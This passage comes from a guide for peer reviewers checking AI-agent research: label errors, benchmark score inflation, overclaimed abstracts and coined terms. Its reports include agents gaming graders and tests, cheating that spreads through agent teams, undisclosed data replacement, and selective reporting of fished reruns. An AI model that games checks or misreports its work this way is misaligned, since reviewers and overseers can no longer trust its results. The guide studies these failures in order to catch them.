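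The protocol also can't remove errors that models share. On the legislators' tweets, every configuration produced an estimate with the opposite sign to the one from the human labels, so a newly released model might well have repeated the error. A study therefore needs a human-labelled sample as well as the protocol. With the sample alone, a researcher could still try many prompts and report the most favourable corrected estimate.

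### What a reviewer should request

For a paper that relies on model labels, a reviewer should ask for:

1. The same details of model, prompt and settings as for an agent's analysis, plus the label definitions and a list of every configuration the researchers tried.
2. A random sample labelled by people who can't see the model's labels and, where possible, don't know which group each text came from.
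3. Both kinds of error rate in each group. In the invented table, accuracy is 90% in both groups, but the model passes 20% of the wrong answers in the tutor group and none in the comparison group.
4. The main result under each of the other configurations, plus one or two models that the reviewer picks.
5. A corrected estimate, next to the estimate from the human labels alone.

Rare labels need particular care because a model can be accurate overall and still greatly overestimate how common they are. If 1% of posts break a rule and a model catches 90% of them but also flags 2% of the harmless ones, the estimated rate will be 2.9%, nearly three times the true rate, even though 98% of the model's labels are correct.

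Agreement among language models is only modest evidence that their labels are correct, because their errors can overlap. Of the tweets that at least one of two models mislabelled, both mislabelled 52% on average, compared with about 13% if their errors had been independent.

The original invented manuscript doesn't say who marked the quiz. If a language model marked it with 90% accuracy, its errors could move each group's mean by up to one point out of ten, and the difference between the groups by up to two, which is more than the reported gain of 0.86 points. With 80 students and ten items there are only 800 answers, so the authors could have all of them hand-marked by someone who doesn't know which students had the tutor.

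## Checking machine-learning experiments run by agents

Papers that propose a machine-learning method often report no p-values. Their main evidence that the new method beats a baseline (an existing method run for comparison) is a score on a benchmark (a shared dataset with a fixed scoring rule). Selection can inflate a benchmark score as easily as it can lower a p-value.

Researchers normally split the data into three parts. They train the model on the training set, compare versions of it on the validation set, and score the final version once on the test set. An agent that runs the whole project often has access to all three.

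### How scores become inflated

If the makers of the invented tutor also built a model to predict which students will fail their final exam, they could make the model look better than it is in several ways.

Agents could choose an easy benchmark, such as predicting which students will fail at a school where last year's grades nearly determine the answer. A benchmark may also be flawed. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the research group Epoch AI had reviewed eight more benchmarks. It verified one, judged three flawed, and lacked the information to judge the other four.

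Leakage occurs when information from the test set reaches the model during training. If one student's records are split between the training and test sets, the model can recognise the student instead of learning the signs that a student is in trouble. A language model may also have read a public benchmark's answers during its original training.

An unsuitable metric can make a useless model look good. If 5% of students fail, a model that predicts a pass for everyone is 95% accurate and finds none of the students who need help.

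The baseline can also be too weak. Most methods have settings that need tuning, such as how fast the model learns. If the developers try 50 settings for their own model and leave the baseline on its defaults, part of the gap between the two comes from the extra tuning.

### The best of 20 runs

Chance alone can produce an impressive gain. Say the developers train 20 variants of their model that are all equally good, with an average accuracy of 80%. Their scores are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 point. Any one score has an 84% chance of falling below 81%, so the chance that all 20 do is 0.84^20, or about 3%. The best variant will therefore beat the average by at least a point 97% of the time. Its average lead grows with the number of variants:

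| Equally good variants tried | Average lead of the best one |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1.2 points |
| 20 | 1.9 points |
| 100 | 2.5 points |
| 1,000 | 3.2 points |

If the paper compares the best of 20 variants with a single run of an equally good baseline, it will report a gain of 1.9 points on average. If the baseline also gets 20 attempts, the expected gain is zero.

The luck can come from the random seed, a number that fixes the model's starting values and the order in which it sees the data, or from the test set, whose students may happen to suit one variant. Choosing the winner on the validation set removes the luck of the test set but not that of the seed. A lucky seed can produce a better model even when the method is no better, so the developers also need to retrain the winner with new seeds.

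A few seeds are rarely enough to compare two methods. With three seeds per method and the same spread of 1 point, the standard error of the difference is about 0.8 points, so a real gain of 1 point would be hard to tell from noise. Detecting it with 80% power would take about 17 seeds per method.

### Planted tests of two research systems

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested whether automated research systems make some of these mistakes. They examined Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that can plan a machine-learning study, run it and write the paper. The task was to work out a hidden rule that accepts or rejects sequences of coloured shapes. They invented the task so that the underlying language models could not have seen it before.

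In the first test, each system had to pick four of 20 datasets, which varied in difficulty and were listed in random order under meaningless names. Each dataset came with the best score so far, which was higher for easier datasets. The AI Scientist v2 took 47% of its choices from the easiest of five difficulty levels, compared with 18% when the researchers left out the scores. Agent Laboratory ignored difficulty, but in 82% of the runs in which it made a choice, it picked the first four datasets on the list.

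To test for leakage, the researchers flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels. Even a model that had learned the rule perfectly would then score only about 80% or 70%, so a much higher score would suggest that the system had seen the test labels. Four of The AI Scientist v2's 20 runs scored 97% or more, but this was because the system had replaced the supplied data with a subset or with data it had generated, not because of leakage. It did not always disclose the replacement in its papers. Agent Laboratory also replaced the data in two of its 20 runs and did not disclose it in either case.

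The third test supplied two equally valid accuracy measures and arranged the errors so that one made the results look better. Neither system favoured that measure. Agent Laboratory reported only the first measure listed in all 20 runs with one order, but usually reported both when the order was reversed. The AI Scientist v2 sometimes used its own measures instead.

The clearest failure was in choosing which experiment to report. Luo and colleagues took sets of five experiments that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test scores. They then reversed only the test scores, so that the experiment with the worst validation score had the best test score. A system that ignored test scores would have made the same choices as before. After the reversal, the AI Scientist v2 chose the experiment with the worst validation score 49% of the time, up from 0%. Agent Laboratory's rate rose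 from 1% to 10%.

### How much the logs and code help

Luo and colleagues then asked a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to find these faults in finished projects. For each of the four faults, it judged 200 projects, half of which had the fault.

| | Paper alone | Paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 51% | 74% |
| Faults found | 47% | 78% |
| Sound projects wrongly flagged | 44% | 30% |

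The model did no better than chance when it had only the paper. Logs and code helped most with leakage, where accuracy rose from 46% to 80%. But the researchers had planted some of the faults, and these may be easier to spot than natural ones.

As with statcheck, false alarms make up a larger share of the flags when faults are rare. If one paper in ten had a given fault, fewer than a quarter of the papers flagged for it from the full records would actually have it. A current model would probably do better, but the reviewer should still check each flag against the log.

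### What later systems do

Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 ran on models that are now well out of date. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder test of newer models. Epoch AI gave 3,000 GPU-hours each to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a better way of training a language model after its initial training. It compared their methods with one from a recent paper by human researchers that neither model had seen. After an adjustment for slower training, Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Fable 5's achieved none.

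Both agents nevertheless reported inflated results, much as in the example of 20 equal variants. They repeated nearly identical training runs, which gave a useless method more chances at a lucky score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (copies of the model saved during training). Its paper mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some metrics, and Sol's paper omitted them. So the agents knew how the reruns would affect the scores, but a reader of either paper would have had little chance of finding out.

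Leakage doesn't seem to have disappeared either. SnipVote's *Agentic data science solutions often contain methodological failures* (2026), an AI-written digest of a paper covering 220 data science tasks, reports that most of the agents' solutions had at least one methodological fault and that solutions with leakage tended to score higher. The digest is weak evidence for how common the faults are, but the link with high scores is to be expected because leakage raises scores.

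### Good experiments and poor judgement

Epoch AI also tests models on its own staff's work and grades the output by the standard it sets for employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models in the November round met that standard on any task. On research tasks, the models relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so an author's assurance that an agent checked its own paper and found it convincing is weak evidence that the paper is sound.

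*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives an October example of such a mistake reaching a paper. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their output limit too low, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A reviewer who sees a surprising failure rate should ask to read some of the failed runs.

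*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) reports a result that at first seems to conflict with this. On eight open-ended machine-learning problems, a model or a human expert proposed experiments, and a separate coding agent carried them out. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), needing less than half the computing time to reach the same score. If anything, the comparison favoured the experts, because it compared the best expert attempt on each problem with an average over the model's runs.

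The two evaluations mostly measure different things. TasteVal's problems give a clear score quickly, while Epoch AI's often require someone to decide what matters. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule and validation data from an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, on four problems, its efficiency relative to experts who had seen both fell by about half, but the drop was not statistically significant with so few problems.

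TasteVal also withheld test scores from whoever was proposing the experiments. An AI auditor checked every run for scores obtained by forbidden means, and people confirmed what it flagged. It flagged none of the final submissions from the four leading models. Among the invalid submissions it found elsewhere, the most common fault was training on the validation set. These precautions make the result more believable, and few papers by agents include them.

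Even here, the models had a weakness relevant to the best-run problem. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, then ignored any single-run gain smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with another seed. Without repeated runs, an agent can be very good at finding improvements and still be unable to tell which are real.

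### Cheating in teams of agents

Large projects increasingly use several agents that read each other's work, so a bad practice can spread among them. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied this in 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent had to write a program that passed a set of tests, but one test was faulty and could be passed only with a trick that the instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed that test, or report the fault.

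In the main experiments, 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' code, with each entry marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in that record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Catching the cheat did not stop it from spreading. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record, nearly always marked as rejected, went on to cheat. Agents may treat acceptance of a cheat as permission, or they may learn from the record a method that works. The second explanation would account for why agents copy even rejected cheats.

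Warnings worked better. With one cheater in the team and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. That fell to 12 after one warning from an honest teammate and to 2 after two warnings. But a single warning was much less effective once the cheat had been accepted into the record, and 82% of agents still cheated.

Cheating could also carry over to a new problem. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem with an empty record in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, so switching to a new agent removed most of the effect.

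Models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid cites other work in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than an OpenAI model, so the ranking may depend on the task.

All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with a planted fault, so the experiments don't show how often cheating spreads in real research. There is at least one case from a research setting, in a preprint described by the website tbreak. In that case, 100 agents were proving mathematical statements and sharing a library of results. After 37 genuine solutions, one agent found a way to fool the automatic grader, and the trick helped clear the remaining 34 problems in 27 minutes. About a quarter of the agents objected but had no way to stop the cheating.

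When a team of agents writes a paper, ten agents that report the same gain may all have used the same exploit. If one agent lets test data into training and the team's automatic check accepts the higher score, the others have a reason to do the same and can see how in the team's shared record. The reviewer should ask for that record, including rejected work, and for one rerun of the main experiment by an agent that has never seen the record.

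### What a reviewer should request

For any machine-learning paper in which agents ran the experiments, a reviewer should ask for:

1. All runs, with their scores, including those that failed or that someone abandoned, and the rule that picked the reported one. The session log shows whether the list is complete.
2. Equal tuning budgets, so that the baseline gets as many settings and as much computing time as the new method.
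3. Several seeds per method, chosen in advance, with the average and the spread instead of the best score.
4. A test set that the agent could not read, and a count of how often anyone scored a model on it. If the agent did have access, the reviewer can borrow the trick of Luo and colleagues, flip a fifth of the test labels and rerun the whole pipeline. On a two-way task, an honest model with 90% accuracy should drop to about 74%.
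5. An ablation for each claimed cause, which means removing one component, leaving everything else alone and running the experiment again.

In Owen and Bye's example of why the ablation matters, Claude Fable 5.1 presented one change as the main novelty of its training method, although that change contributed little to the score. The invented manuscript credits its tutor's success to "epistemic pacing", but it compares students who had the tutor with students who had no tutor. An ablation would give a third group the same tutor with the pacing switched off.

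## Comparing the wording of claims with the evidence

A study can pass all the earlier checks and still support less than its abstract claims. The abstract's wording matters because many readers read only the abstract. *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that clinicians are 2.4 times as likely to read an abstract as a full article.

A reviewer can compare the wording with the evidence in four steps:

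1. List every claim in the title, abstract and conclusion. One sentence may contain several.
2. Next to each claim, write down the table, figure or test that supports it. If there is none, leave a blank.
3. Compare the claim with that evidence on five points: who took part, what the researchers measured, whether the design can show cause and effect, how certain the result is, and whether it is new.
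4. Rewrite the claim so that it goes no further than the evidence on any of the five.

The last step makes the review much more useful because an author who disagrees with a replacement sentence has to argue about a particular piece of evidence, whereas they can dismiss a general comment like "the abstract overclaims".

In step 2, finding the same numbers in the results isn't enough. *Provenance Before Prose* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a drug study that found a decrease. An AI-written report of the study got the direction wrong, but an automatic fact-checking method gave the report a perfect score because all its numbers appeared in the source.

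### Spin in medical abstracts

Medical researchers have studied this problem for years. They call it "spin", meaning reporting that distorts the interpretation of results and makes them look more favourable. Spin can be deliberate or careless. *'Spin' in published biomedical literature* (Chiu, Grundy and Bero, 2017) reviewed 35 reports that measured spin in clinical trials, observational studies, studies of diagnostic tests and systematic reviews. *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (Ajdovec, Robnik-Šikonja and Šuster, 2026) cites audits that found spin in 47 to 71% of the abstracts of trials that did not confirm their hypothesis. The rate is probably lower in trials that succeeded, since the researchers have less to disguise.

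Even experts are susceptible to spin. In a 2014 experiment that Yun and colleagues build on, researchers took 30 abstracts that put spin on cancer trials with no significant result on the main outcome, and wrote a neutral version of each. Experts who read the spun versions rated the treatments 0.71 points more beneficial, on a scale from 0 to 10, than those who read the neutral versions.

One form of spin is outcome switching, in which authors report a different outcome from the one they planned. The change can be small. For example, if a trial planned to measure blood pressure but reports only systolic pressure (the upper of the two readings), readers can't tell what happened to the lower one. Ajdovec and colleagues had small open-weight language models judge whether 2,496 pairs of planned and reported outcomes matched. A majority vote of three models was right 90% of the time, compared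 with 79% for a program that always answered "different". The vote wrongly labelled about a fifth of the matching pairs "different".

### Five ways a claim outgrows its evidence

Changing the verb often turns a reported association into a causal claim. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) gives an example. A study of women who had had diabetes in pregnancy found that each additional healthy factor "was associated with" a lower risk of type 2 diabetes. ChatGPT-4o summarised this as every additional healthy choice "significantly lowers the risk". Women with healthier habits may also have higher incomes or better medical care, which could explain some of the difference in risk. A reviewer should look for words such as "lowers", "improves", "drives" and "impact", and check that the study randomised its participants or otherwise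 ruled out alternative explanations.

Even a randomised trial shows only that something worked, and authors often add a reason they haven't tested. *ScientistCrew* (Nguyen and Bagci, 2026) describes a paper that AI agents wrote about training classifiers on partly mislabelled data. Its proposed remedy was to discard any example whose label a separately trained model disagreed with. The paper said this worked because the model "is usually right" when it disagrees with a label, but nobody had measured how often it was. Words like "through", "by" and "because" often introduce an untested explanation like this.

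Claims can also cover a whole class when the study tested only part of it. The same paper opened its abstract with "Label noise lowers the accuracy of linear classifiers", but the study had tested only one, logistic regression, on two small datasets. Those results can't show that the claim holds for linear classifiers in general, though it may well be true.

Researchers can easily mistake a non-significant difference for no difference. Yun and colleagues reproduce the abstract of a trial with 400 women comparing two treatments for advanced breast cancer. The trial's researchers concluded that treatment A was "at least as effective" as treatment B. The hazard ratio, which compares how fast the disease progressed in the two groups, was 0.92, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 1.14. Progression under treatment A could have been anywhere from 26% slower to 14% faster than under treatment B. To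 claim that A is at least as good, the researchers would have to state in advance how much worse it could be without mattering, and then show that the interval excludes anything worse.

The neutral version of this abstract has a similar fault. It describes treatment A as "not more effective", but the interval includes a 26% lower rate of progression, and many patients would consider a treatment with that effect more effective. A safer conclusion is that the trial did not establish which treatment delays progression longer.

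Finally, authors can present a known result as new. An earlier paper by Nguyen and Bagci's system on the same study introduced the filter as "a method" although it was already known. An AI reviewer in the system asked for the paper to be presented as a measurement of an existing filter. Novelty is the only one of the five points that a reviewer can't check from the paper and its data. Checking novelty requires a literature search, preferably for what the method does, since earlier researchers may have called it something else.

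### How language models change the strength of a claim

A model that drafts or edits an abstract can introduce these faults into text that was accurate. Peters and Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They counted a conclusion as broad if it described results as true of a whole category ("parental warmth is protective"), put a past finding in the present tense, or recommended an action. The table gives the number of broad conclusions for 100 medical abstracts when the prompt only asked for a summary and when it also told the model not to introduce inaccuracies.

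| Text | Plain request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20 | 20 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

For three of these models, asking for accuracy made the problem worse. Peters and Chin-Yee can't say why.

Peters and Chin-Yee conclude that the Claude models did not share the tendency to overgeneralise, because the models' summaries did not differ significantly from the originals. This again treats a non-significant result as no effect. Claude 3.7 Sonnet doubled the number of broad conclusions (p = 0.064). ChatGPT-4.5 produced one more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet (p = 0.047), so they count it among the models that overgeneralise.

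A broad conclusion can also be justified. Changing "coffee did not cause" to "coffee does not cause" counts as an overgeneralisation here, but in some cases the evidence would support the present tense. One possible reason language models overgeneralise comes from *Generics in science communication* (2026), a survey comparison in which models rated scientific conclusions and general statements higher than both laypeople and experts did.

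Newer models still change how certain a finding sounds. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked five models to paraphrase 397 single-sentence scientific findings. Between 37.5% and 64% of the paraphrases differed from the original in certainty. When the models rewrote the findings as newspaper reports, the rate reached 75%. Across these and similar medical tasks, most of the models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise the certainty as to lower it.

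Small changes can also accumulate. One Claude model made 20% of sentences from radiology reports sound more certain after one paraphrase, and 40% after five. Repeatedly asking an agent to polish an abstract carries the same risk. These rates rely on another model's judgement of which text sounded more certain. That model agreed with the average human view better than a typical individual did, but people disagreed considerably about certainty.

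*SciZoom* (2026) reports that hedging words such as "may", "suggest" and "likely" fell from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words in published machine-learning abstracts after language models came into use. Other changes in the field could also explain the drop.

A different request can make a model weaken claims instead. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to revise 77 paragraphs from computer science papers written before ChatGPT so that they would hold up under peer review. GPT-6-astra toned down 38% of the claims and retracted another 7.9%, while Claude Opus 5.5 toned down 12% and retracted 0.4%. When asked only to polish the paragraphs, none of the models added unsupported caveats.

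Two doctoral students compared a selection of GPT-6-astra's changes with the full papers. Most of the retractions corrected overstated claims or explanations, but most of the added caveats contained nothing new to a careful reader. AI reviewers still gave the revised paragraphs lower scores when the caveats were removed, while people in a small study found the paragraphs with caveats harder to read.

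The number of hedges in a paper is a poor guide to whether it overclaims. Caveats need to be checked just as claims do, to see whether they describe limitations the study actually has. A phrase like "in the evaluated settings" does little good if the reader can't tell what the settings were.

### When the estimates stay the same and the verdict changes

An agent can also overclaim when it turns a table of estimates into a verdict. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, gave Claude Code and Codex the data from the immigration project and asked whether immigration reduces support for social policies. Each agent did the task 20 times with a neutral prompt and another 20 times with an instruction to explore defensible alternatives and select the results that "most closely align" with the hypothesis.

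| | Runs that declared support | Estimates significantly in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, neutral | 2 of 20 | 18.7% |
| Claude Code, told to seek support | 18 of 20 | 26.0% |
| Codex, neutral | 3 of 20 | 23.4% |
| Codex, told to seek support | 5 of 20 | 24.7% |

Claude Code's verdicts reversed, although the share of its estimates that supported the hypothesis rose only from 18.7% to 26.0%. With only 20 runs per condition, that rise could be chance or a real shift, but either way it is far too small to justify the change in verdicts. The experiment covers one hypothesis and two agents, and Miao and colleagues' agents did shift their estimates on the same question when they were required to search through 100 models.

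Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the reversal mostly to missing decision rules. A decision rule specifies in advance which results would count as support, for example at least four significant negative estimates out of six. Claude Code's plan had no such rule in 9 of the neutral runs and 12 of the others, and Claude Code declared support in at least 10 of those 12.

Their own counts suggest that this is only part of the explanation. The agent declared support in 18 of the 20 runs, and only 12 runs lacked a rule, so it must have declared support in at least 6 of the 8 runs with a rule. With the neutral prompt, it declared support in none of the 11 runs with a rule. The agent seems to have ignored or loosened many of its rules, since only 2 of the 20 conclusions quoted the rule in the plan, compared with 10 before. In one run, it found that 16 of its 18 main estimates were in the hypothesised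 direction and only then decided that this was enough.

A reviewer can guard against overclaiming by reading the results table and writing down a verdict before reading the conclusion. If the plan contains a decision rule, the reviewer should apply it to the results and check whether it leads to the paper's conclusion.

### A score for overstatement

Some researchers have tried to automate the comparison between claims and evidence. James, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *RIGOURATE*, trained a model to give each claim in a machine-learning paper a score from 0 (well supported) to 1 (clearly overstated). They built the training data from 872 conference papers with public peer reviews:

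1. Eight language models picked out the sentences in the abstract and introduction that state the authors' own claims, 10,641 in all.
2. The models searched the rest of the paper for text, tables and figures relevant to each claim.
3. They scored each claim, first from the paper alone and then again with each peer review as context.
4. The researchers trained smaller models to predict these scores and give a short reason. For testing, they used the average score for each claim.

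To see whether the trained model responds to wording, it was given several versions of one claim with the same evidence. The claim was about how a language model's internal representations of sentences move towards a central point during training. A version that claimed to "formally prove" this scored 0.85, because the paper contained experiments but no proof. A version that called the movement "one of several dynamics" scored 0.1.

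On papers it had not seen, the best of the trained models gave scores that correlated at 0.65 with the reference scores and differed from them by 0.15 on average, so the difference between a score of 0.3 and one of 0.4 means little. The reference scores themselves came from a panel of larger language models. Two people checked only 30 of the claims, and their agreement with the automatic scores was 0.62, where 1 is perfect. This is decent evidence that a small model can imitate the panel, but much weaker evidence that the panel is right. A reviewer should treat a high score as a reason to reread the sentence, but a low score does not guarantee that the claim fits its evidence, because an author could probably lower the score by adding vague hedges.

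Deciding whether evidence supports a claim is difficult even outside research papers. *Evidence-Ledger Adjudication for Claim-Evidence Traceability* (2026) tested an agent on 2,335 cases from general, climate and scientific fact-checking. The agent correctly identified the relation between the claim and the evidence in 68% of them.

### Checking sentences against a list of claims

ScientistCrew, the system that produced the paper on wrong labels, uses 30 AI agents to write papers from a project's code and results. Before drafting, one agent compiles a ledger of the claims the paper may make, with the evidence, scope and strength of each. After drafting, a claim auditor agent compares every claim in the text with the ledger.

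Nguyen and Bagci tested the auditor by rewriting six claims in a finished paper so that they went beyond the evidence. In one, they changed "on digits" to "on both datasets". In another, they replaced an admission that the study had not compared its filter with any other method with a claim that the filter outperformed existing ones. The auditor flagged all six in each of three repetitions. It raised two false alarms in 57 checks of unaltered sentences.

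Real overclaims were harder to catch. Two people reviewed five finished papers by hand, two from ScientistCrew and three from a single agent. Only one of the 618 numbers they checked was wrong, but they found five sentences that claimed too much. The auditor caught three of the five and also flagged 24 of the 173 sentences that the reviewers accepted.

The ledger caused at least one of the misses. It contained a well-supported claim about logistic regression, and the auditor matched a sentence about "a linear classifier" to that claim and passed it. When the auditor read the same paper without the ledger, it flagged the sentence. Nguyen and Bagci therefore changed the ledger so that it also lists what the study did not test, such as linear classifiers other than logistic regression. Any sentence with a word like "every" or "consistently" now also needs its own check, and the ledger must include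 the number of settings in which such a claim holds.

With these rules, the auditor caught four of the five and flagged 21 acceptable sentences, so about one flag in six was right. The researchers wrote the rules after seeing the answers, so even this modest improvement is uncertain. The six planted errors all came from one paper, and most of them contradicted its results outright. A perfect score on them is weak evidence that the auditor can catch sentences that are only slightly too broad.

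A human reviewer can also use the list of untested things. For each claim, the reviewer can take a minute to write down the wider group that a reader would naturally think of and the part of that group that the study covered.

### Fixing the claims before the prose

Fan and colleagues go further and don't let the writing model choose the claims. In their method, claim-locked reporting, a program turns the statistical results into a list of permitted claims, each with its source, numbers, direction and maximum strength. A second program checks for known risks and can ban a claim or lower its maximum strength, but not raise it. A third program prints the numbers and tables, and the language model writes only the sentences that connect them.

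One example is a brain-scan study of obesity. Before the analysis adjusted for body mass index (BMI), 10,041 connections between brain regions differed between obese people and people of normal weight, but only 8 did after the adjustment. The researchers had used BMI to define the two groups, so being in the obese group predicted almost nothing beyond BMI. A model writing freely might report only the 10,041. Claim-locked reporting treats the two numbers as a single claim and forbids phrases such as "independent obesity effect".

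Fan and colleagues mainly tested whether repeated runs on the same results would report the same numbers. With a template whose blanks a language model fills in, the overlap between runs was 61.1% for brain scans and 79.5% for clinical trials. With claim-locked reporting, it was 98.5% and 100%. In a hand check of 120 trial reports per method, claim-locked reporting never reversed the direction of a result, while the six alternatives each reversed between 6 and 17 results.

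The design nearly guarantees these results, because a program that prints the direction from a list can't change it. The trial test also left out every non-significant result, so it doesn't show whether the method would prevent a conclusion like "at least as effective" in the breast cancer trial. The method can also repeat the same error in every report. If someone built the list for the invented manuscript from its one reported analysis, every report would include the gain of 0.86 points and omit the other 23 analyses.

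### Rewriting the tutor claim

The abstract of the invented manuscript claims that the tutor "improves learning through epistemic pacing". The five points of comparison give:

| | In the invented abstract | In the invented study |
|---|---|---|
| Who took part | No group named, so students in general | 80 students in one trial |
| What was measured | Learning | One ten-item quiz, taken immediately afterwards |
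| Cause | The tutor, working through its pacing | Students with the tutor compared with students without it; nobody measured or varied the pacing |
| Certainty | "Improves", without qualification | A gain of 0.73 points for all students, with an interval that includes zero |
| Novelty | A new name, which suggests a new method | No comparison with other tutors |

"Learning" suggests a lasting gain, but the log includes a second quiz two weeks later, and none of its six analyses was significant. The authors can't leave that quiz out and still claim that students learned, even though its results don't prove that the gain had faded. "Improves" is a causal claim, and the manuscript doesn't say whether the researchers assigned students to the tutor at random. If students chose the tutor, the keener ones may have ended up in that group.

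The evidence supports a sentence such as "In a trial with 80 students, those who had the AI tutor scored 0.73 points higher on a ten-point quiz taken immediately afterwards (95% interval −0.13 to 1.58), so it remains unclear whether the tutor raises scores."

The results section can then report the 0.86 points as an exploratory finding, explain the three-minute rule, and give the second quiz's own estimate and interval. Pacing can stay in the description of the tutor, and in the discussion as an untested explanation.

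A reviewer who had not seen the log would not know about the 0.73, but could still ask the authors to replace "learning" with "score on the immediate quiz" and remove pacing from the claim.

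## Testing newly coined terms and judging polished prose

"Epistemic pacing" in the invented manuscript is a coined term, a new name that a paper introduces for something, whether or not the thing is new or anyone has measured it. Even if the term is cut from the main claim, it may remain elsewhere in the manuscript, and readers could conclude that the trial discovered something with that name.

Coined terms can be useful. "P-hacking" gave researchers a short name for a practice they often needed to discuss and used to describe at length. A coined term does harm when it makes an ordinary result look like a discovery, or an untested explanation look established. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018) warns that a name's everyday meaning can bring in connotations nobody has argued for, citing machine-learning techniques named "curiosity" and "fear". A reader who hears that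 a program has curiosity may assume it wants to learn, when the word might only refer to a bonus in its scoring rule.

### Five tests for a coined term

A reviewer can ask:

1. Do the authors define the term well enough for a stranger to recognise a case of it?
2. Does a sentence lose anything when plain words replace the term?
3. How did the authors measure it?
4. Could that measure have shown that it was absent?
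5. Does the thing already have a name?

The questions about measurement come from a long debate in psychology over construct validity, which is whether a measure captures what it is supposed to measure. A construct is something researchers can't observe directly, such as job satisfaction, so they infer it from evidence like questionnaire answers. *Proliferation of measures contributes to advancing psychological science* credits the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl with the idea that researchers should spell out how a construct relates to other constructs and to things they can observe. For example, if job satisfaction makes people stay in their jobs, people who score high on the questionnaire should resign less often. If they don't, either the questionnaire or the theory is wrong.

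Some researchers define a construct as whatever their instrument measures. *Psychology's Questionable Research Fundamentals (QRFs)* points out that this can lead to circular reasoning. These researchers can say exactly how they measured the construct, but no result could count against its existence. The reviewer therefore also has to ask whether the measure could have shown that the construct was absent.

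Names can mislead in two ways. In the jingle fallacy, people assume that two things are the same because they share a name. This mistake is easy to make with questionnaires. According to *Psychological measures aren’t toothbrushes*, one database of psychological tests contains 15 different tests called "job satisfaction scale". In the jangle fallacy, people assume that one thing is two because it has two names. *Escaping the Jingle-Jangle Jungle* gives "grit" and "conscientiousness" as an example.

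A new term isn't necessarily redundant just because an older one names something similar. *Beyond redundancy* argues that researchers who worry mainly about duplicate names can mistake real differences for needless ones. Blötner (2025), in *Extending Lawson and Robins’ (2021) guideline*, suggests testing for such differences by predicting where two measures should relate differently to a third variable, then checking whether they do. Someone who believes grit differs from conscientiousness might predict that grit is more closely related to finishing a marathon, and then measure both traits in the same runners.

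Reviewers usually waste effort when they try to choose the best term. *A Conceptual Framework to Integrate Research Programs on Self-Regulation in Education* notes that such disputes rarely end, because each overlapping construct has some evidence in its favour. It is more productive to ask authors who coin a new term to cite the older one and name one result that would differ if the two terms described different things.

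### Applying the tests to "epistemic pacing"

In the invented manuscript, "epistemic pacing" means that the tutor waits for students to explain their answers. This definition is incomplete because it leaves out how long the tutor waits and whether "I guessed" counts as an explanation. Even so, the plain wording is easier to understand than the coined term, which adds only the suggestion that the manuscript reports a discovery about how people come to know things.

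The paper never measures pacing, but the tutor's chat records could be used to count how often, after an answer, the tutor held back the next question until the student had given an explanation. A count close to zero would show that pacing was absent. Quiz scores could not show this, because they might rise for many other reasons. A high count would show only that the tutor waited, and an ablation would still be needed to find out whether waiting helped.

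Education researchers also have older terms for related ideas: "wait time" for the pause after a teacher's question, and "self-explanation" for having students explain material as they learn it. The paper should cite that work and explain how its tutor differs. If it can't identify a difference, it should replace the new term with the plain description.

### Searching for an older name

Searching for "epistemic pacing" would probably find only the authors' own paper, so the plain wording is a better query.

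AI tools can help with this search, but some judge novelty poorly. *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research* (2025) found that an early version of The AI Scientist classified several well-known ideas as new, including micro-batching, a standard way of training a model on small groups of examples.

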